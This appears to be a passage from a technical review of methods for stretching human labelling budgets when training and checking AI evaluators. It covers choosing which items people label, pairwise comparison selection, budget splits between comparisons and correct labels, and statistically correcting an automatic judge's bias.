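LLaMA's labels made a large difference when there were few human ones and very little when there were 2,000.

Human labels for randomly chosen posts replaced a wrong label in the training data 19.1% of the time. Choosing posts on which BERT and LLaMA disagreed raised this share to 27.3% but barely improved the classifier. With 200 human labels, the average AUC differed by less than 0.01 between ways of choosing posts, and with 2,000 it ranged only from 0.899 to 0.906. One possible reason is that people also find the disputed posts hard, so their labels may be less consistent.

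The choice of posts mattered more in two of the six combinations. When the researchers chose the posts LLaMA was least sure about, the classifier needed 800 human labels in both to beat the best method that used none. With random posts, it needed 1,200 in one and 1,600 in the other. Across all six, the best combination of methods needed between 200 and 800 human labels. On the official test set for one of the collections, however, the method they tested did not beat LLaMA even with 2,000.

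Sending people only the cases LLaMA was uncertain about would have missed many errors here too. In one collection, 35% of LLaMA's high-confidence labels were wrong, and 99% of those errors labeled a post hateful when people had not.

### Which comparisons to buy

If people are going to rank many replies by comparing them in pairs, the choice of pairs affects how much they need to do. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, propose a method called Swiss InfoGain, based on the Swiss system used in chess tournaments. After each round of comparisons, it estimates the probability *p* that one item would beat another and favours pairs with a high value of

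*p* × (1 − *p*)

An even match scores 0.25, and one that the favourite would win 90% of the time scores 0.09. At 99%, the score is about 0.01, so there is little point in asking a person to judge the match.

In simulations with 100 items, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual method, which pairs items at random and fits a Bradley–Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

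This saving of 86% is unlikely to carry over to most dialogue data. The simulation used no real raters or text, and any item could be compared with any other. Raters cannot sensibly compare replies to different conversations, and a single conversation usually has only a few candidate replies. The method is better suited to comparing many chatbots, provided that raters can wait for the results of one round before starting the next.

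West-of-N chose pairs in which one reply was clearly better than the other, because a preference model had to label them. Human raters are expensive, so it is better to give them pairs where it is still unclear which reply is better, as long as one really is.

A developer may also have to decide between comparisons and full ratings. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, studied this for items that already have two free labels from different models. A person can say which label is closer to the truth, at a cost of 1 unit, or provide the correct label, at a higher cost of ρ units. The budget *B* limits the numbers of each:

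ρ × correct labels + comparisons ≤ *B*

Suppose a comparison costs $0.30 and a correct label costs $1.20, so the cost ratio ρ is 4. A budget of $1,200 buys 1,000 correct labels, 4,000 comparisons, or a mixture such as 500 correct labels and 2,000 comparisons.

Dong and colleagues prove that some correct labels are always necessary. If two models rate a reply 4 and 4.5 but it deserves a 2, a comparison shows only that 4 is closer. No number of comparisons would reveal that both models' ratings are much too high. Comparisons are worth buying as well if they add enough information for their price. The method estimates how much they add from a small set of items with correct labels, then divides the budget to make the final result as precise as possible.

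The result is a statistic, such as the relationship between cautious wording and politeness in online requests, so the best division for training an evaluator could be different. The researchers also derived the comparisons in the politeness example from existing human scores, and real comparisons would contain mistakes of their own.

### Correcting a judge's average error

A random sample of human ratings can show how far a judge is off on average. Suppose a judge gives a chatbot's 10,000 replies an average of 3.9 out of 5. People rate 200 of the replies, chosen at random. On those 200, the judge's average is 3.95 and the people's is 3.55, so the judge is 0.4 points too generous. The corrected average is

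3.9 − 0.4 = 3.5

The people's own average of 3.55 is also an estimate, but a less precise one, because the 200 replies might be slightly better or worse than the rest. The judge's scores for all 10,000 correct for this. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the differences between the judge and people have one of 0.8. The margin of error is then

- 1.96 × 1.2 / √200 = 0.17 for the human ratings alone
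- 1.96 × 0.8 / √200 = 0.11 for the corrected average

People would have to rate 450 replies to get the same precision without the judge.

The correction is particularly useful for comparing chatbots, because a judge may overrate one more than the other. Suppose a judge gives chatbot A an average of 4.0 and chatbot B an average of 3.7. Separate samples of 200 replies show that it overrates A's long-winded replies by 0.6 points and B's by only 0.1. The corrected averages are 3.4 for A and 3.6 for B. The margin of error for the difference is 0.16, so B's lead is probably real.

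A poor automatic judge can make the estimate less precise than one from the human ratings alone. If the judge's scores vary as much as the human ratings do, the corrected average is more precise only when the scores and ratings correlate above 0.5. Many judges do not reach that correlation on conversations.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) saw this happen with social-science texts. One task was to estimate how the share of hate speech differed between Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, using 300 human labels and a language model's probabilities for all 2,974 comments. The table shows the typical error of the estimates in percentage points.

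| Language model | Direct correction | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.78 | 4.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.84 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.62 | 4.78 |

The human labels alone gave an error of 5.23, so direct correction helped with only one of the three models. Learned correction, which first uses the human labels to estimate how much weight to give the model's probabilities, helped with all three. Wang and Li also found that a model's probabilities were more useful for correction than its final verdicts, so developers should store the probabilities when a judge provides them.

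The sample has to be random, or at least chosen with known probabilities. If people rate only the replies a judge is unsure about, its average error on those replies may be quite different from its error on the rest. A developer who wants to concentrate on uncertain replies can have people rate a random 10% of them and 1% of the others, then count each difference between the human and automatic ratings 10 times for an uncertain reply and 100 times for any other. The method cannot correct a mistake that the human raters share, because it treats their ratings as the truth.

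### From averages to individual scores

Subtracting 0.4 from every score improves the average but doesn't help an evaluator trained on preference pairs, because the differences between scores stay the same. To improve the pairs, the correction has to vary between replies. Suppose the human sample shows that a judge overrates replies by 0.3 points for every 100 words. Correcting for this lowers a 50-word reply from 4.0 to 3.85 and a 250-word reply from 4.3 to 3.55, so the shorter reply becomes the preferred one.

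*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) fits a more flexible correction that also allows for differences between raters. Its judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers nine questions about a conversation, rating qualities such as naturalness, conciseness, citation quality and overall satisfaction. The judge's probabilities for every possible answer to each question go into a small neural network, which predicts how a particular person would answer. The network has weights shared by all raters, plus a set for each rater that adjusts them, so it can learn that one rater is strict and another dislikes long answers.

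The training data were 250 simulated conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Three of 24 professional annotators rated each conversation, and 741 sets of ratings remained after quality checks. The network was first trained to predict the answers to all nine questions, and training then focused on overall satisfaction.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the network on simulated conversations that were not in its training data, and on 223 real ones in which the users were 13 of the same annotators. The table shows how well different methods predicted overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. Error is given as root mean squared error.

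| Method | Error, simulated | Correlation, simulated | Error, real | Correlation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same average score every time | 0.82 | none | 0.82 | none |
| Judge's overall score | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Judge's overall score, calibrated | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers, calibrated | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The judge's score predicted the raters' scores less accurately than giving every conversation the average score. Calibrating it helped only a little, because the judge's score contained little information about what the raters thought. Most of the improvement came from the answers to the other eight questions.

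The errors and correlations in the last row are inconsistent. If the error falls from 0.82 to 0.40, the predictions must have a correlation of at least 0.87 with the same ratings, but the reported correlation is 0.40. The researchers may have calculated the two figures differently. For ranking conversations, the correlation is the more relevant and more cautious figure.

Without the personal weights, the correlation on real conversations fell from 0.35 to 0.20, and the error rose from 0.42 to 0.60. Relying on these weights limits the method, since a new rater has none until they have rated some conversations. To score a new chatbot, a developer could average the predictions for all the known raters.

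Better answers from the judge would help more than a better network. When Hashemi and colleagues gave the network each rater's real answers to the other eight questions, the correlation on real conversations rose to 0.72. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is an old model, and a current one would probably match the raters' answers more closely.

### Why mixed budgets did worse

Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixtures of human and synthetic pairs mostly did worse than the better source alone, probably because they split the money without choosing which items people should label. Their human and synthetic pairs came from separate conversations, so no human label corrected a synthetic one. In RLTHF and the hate-speech study, people and the language model labelled items from the same pool, and the human labels replaced the model's mistakes. Skywork used human labels to help decide which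 automatic labels to keep.

This explanation is untested. Banerjee and colleagues leave testing small amounts of targeted human data to future work, and the other studies used different data and models. In the hate-speech results, randomly chosen human labels worked nearly as well as carefully selected ones, which suggests that careful selection may matter less than having people label the same pool. The kind of model could matter too, since Banerjee and colleagues trained chat models, not evaluators.

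A direct test would start with one set of synthetic pairs and spend the same amount on human labels for each of three groups: random pairs from the set, pairs from the set that a reward model flags as doubtful, and pairs from separate conversations. If the first two groups produced equally good evaluators and the third produced a worse one, the advantage would come from correcting labels within the set, and developers could pick pairs to correct at random.
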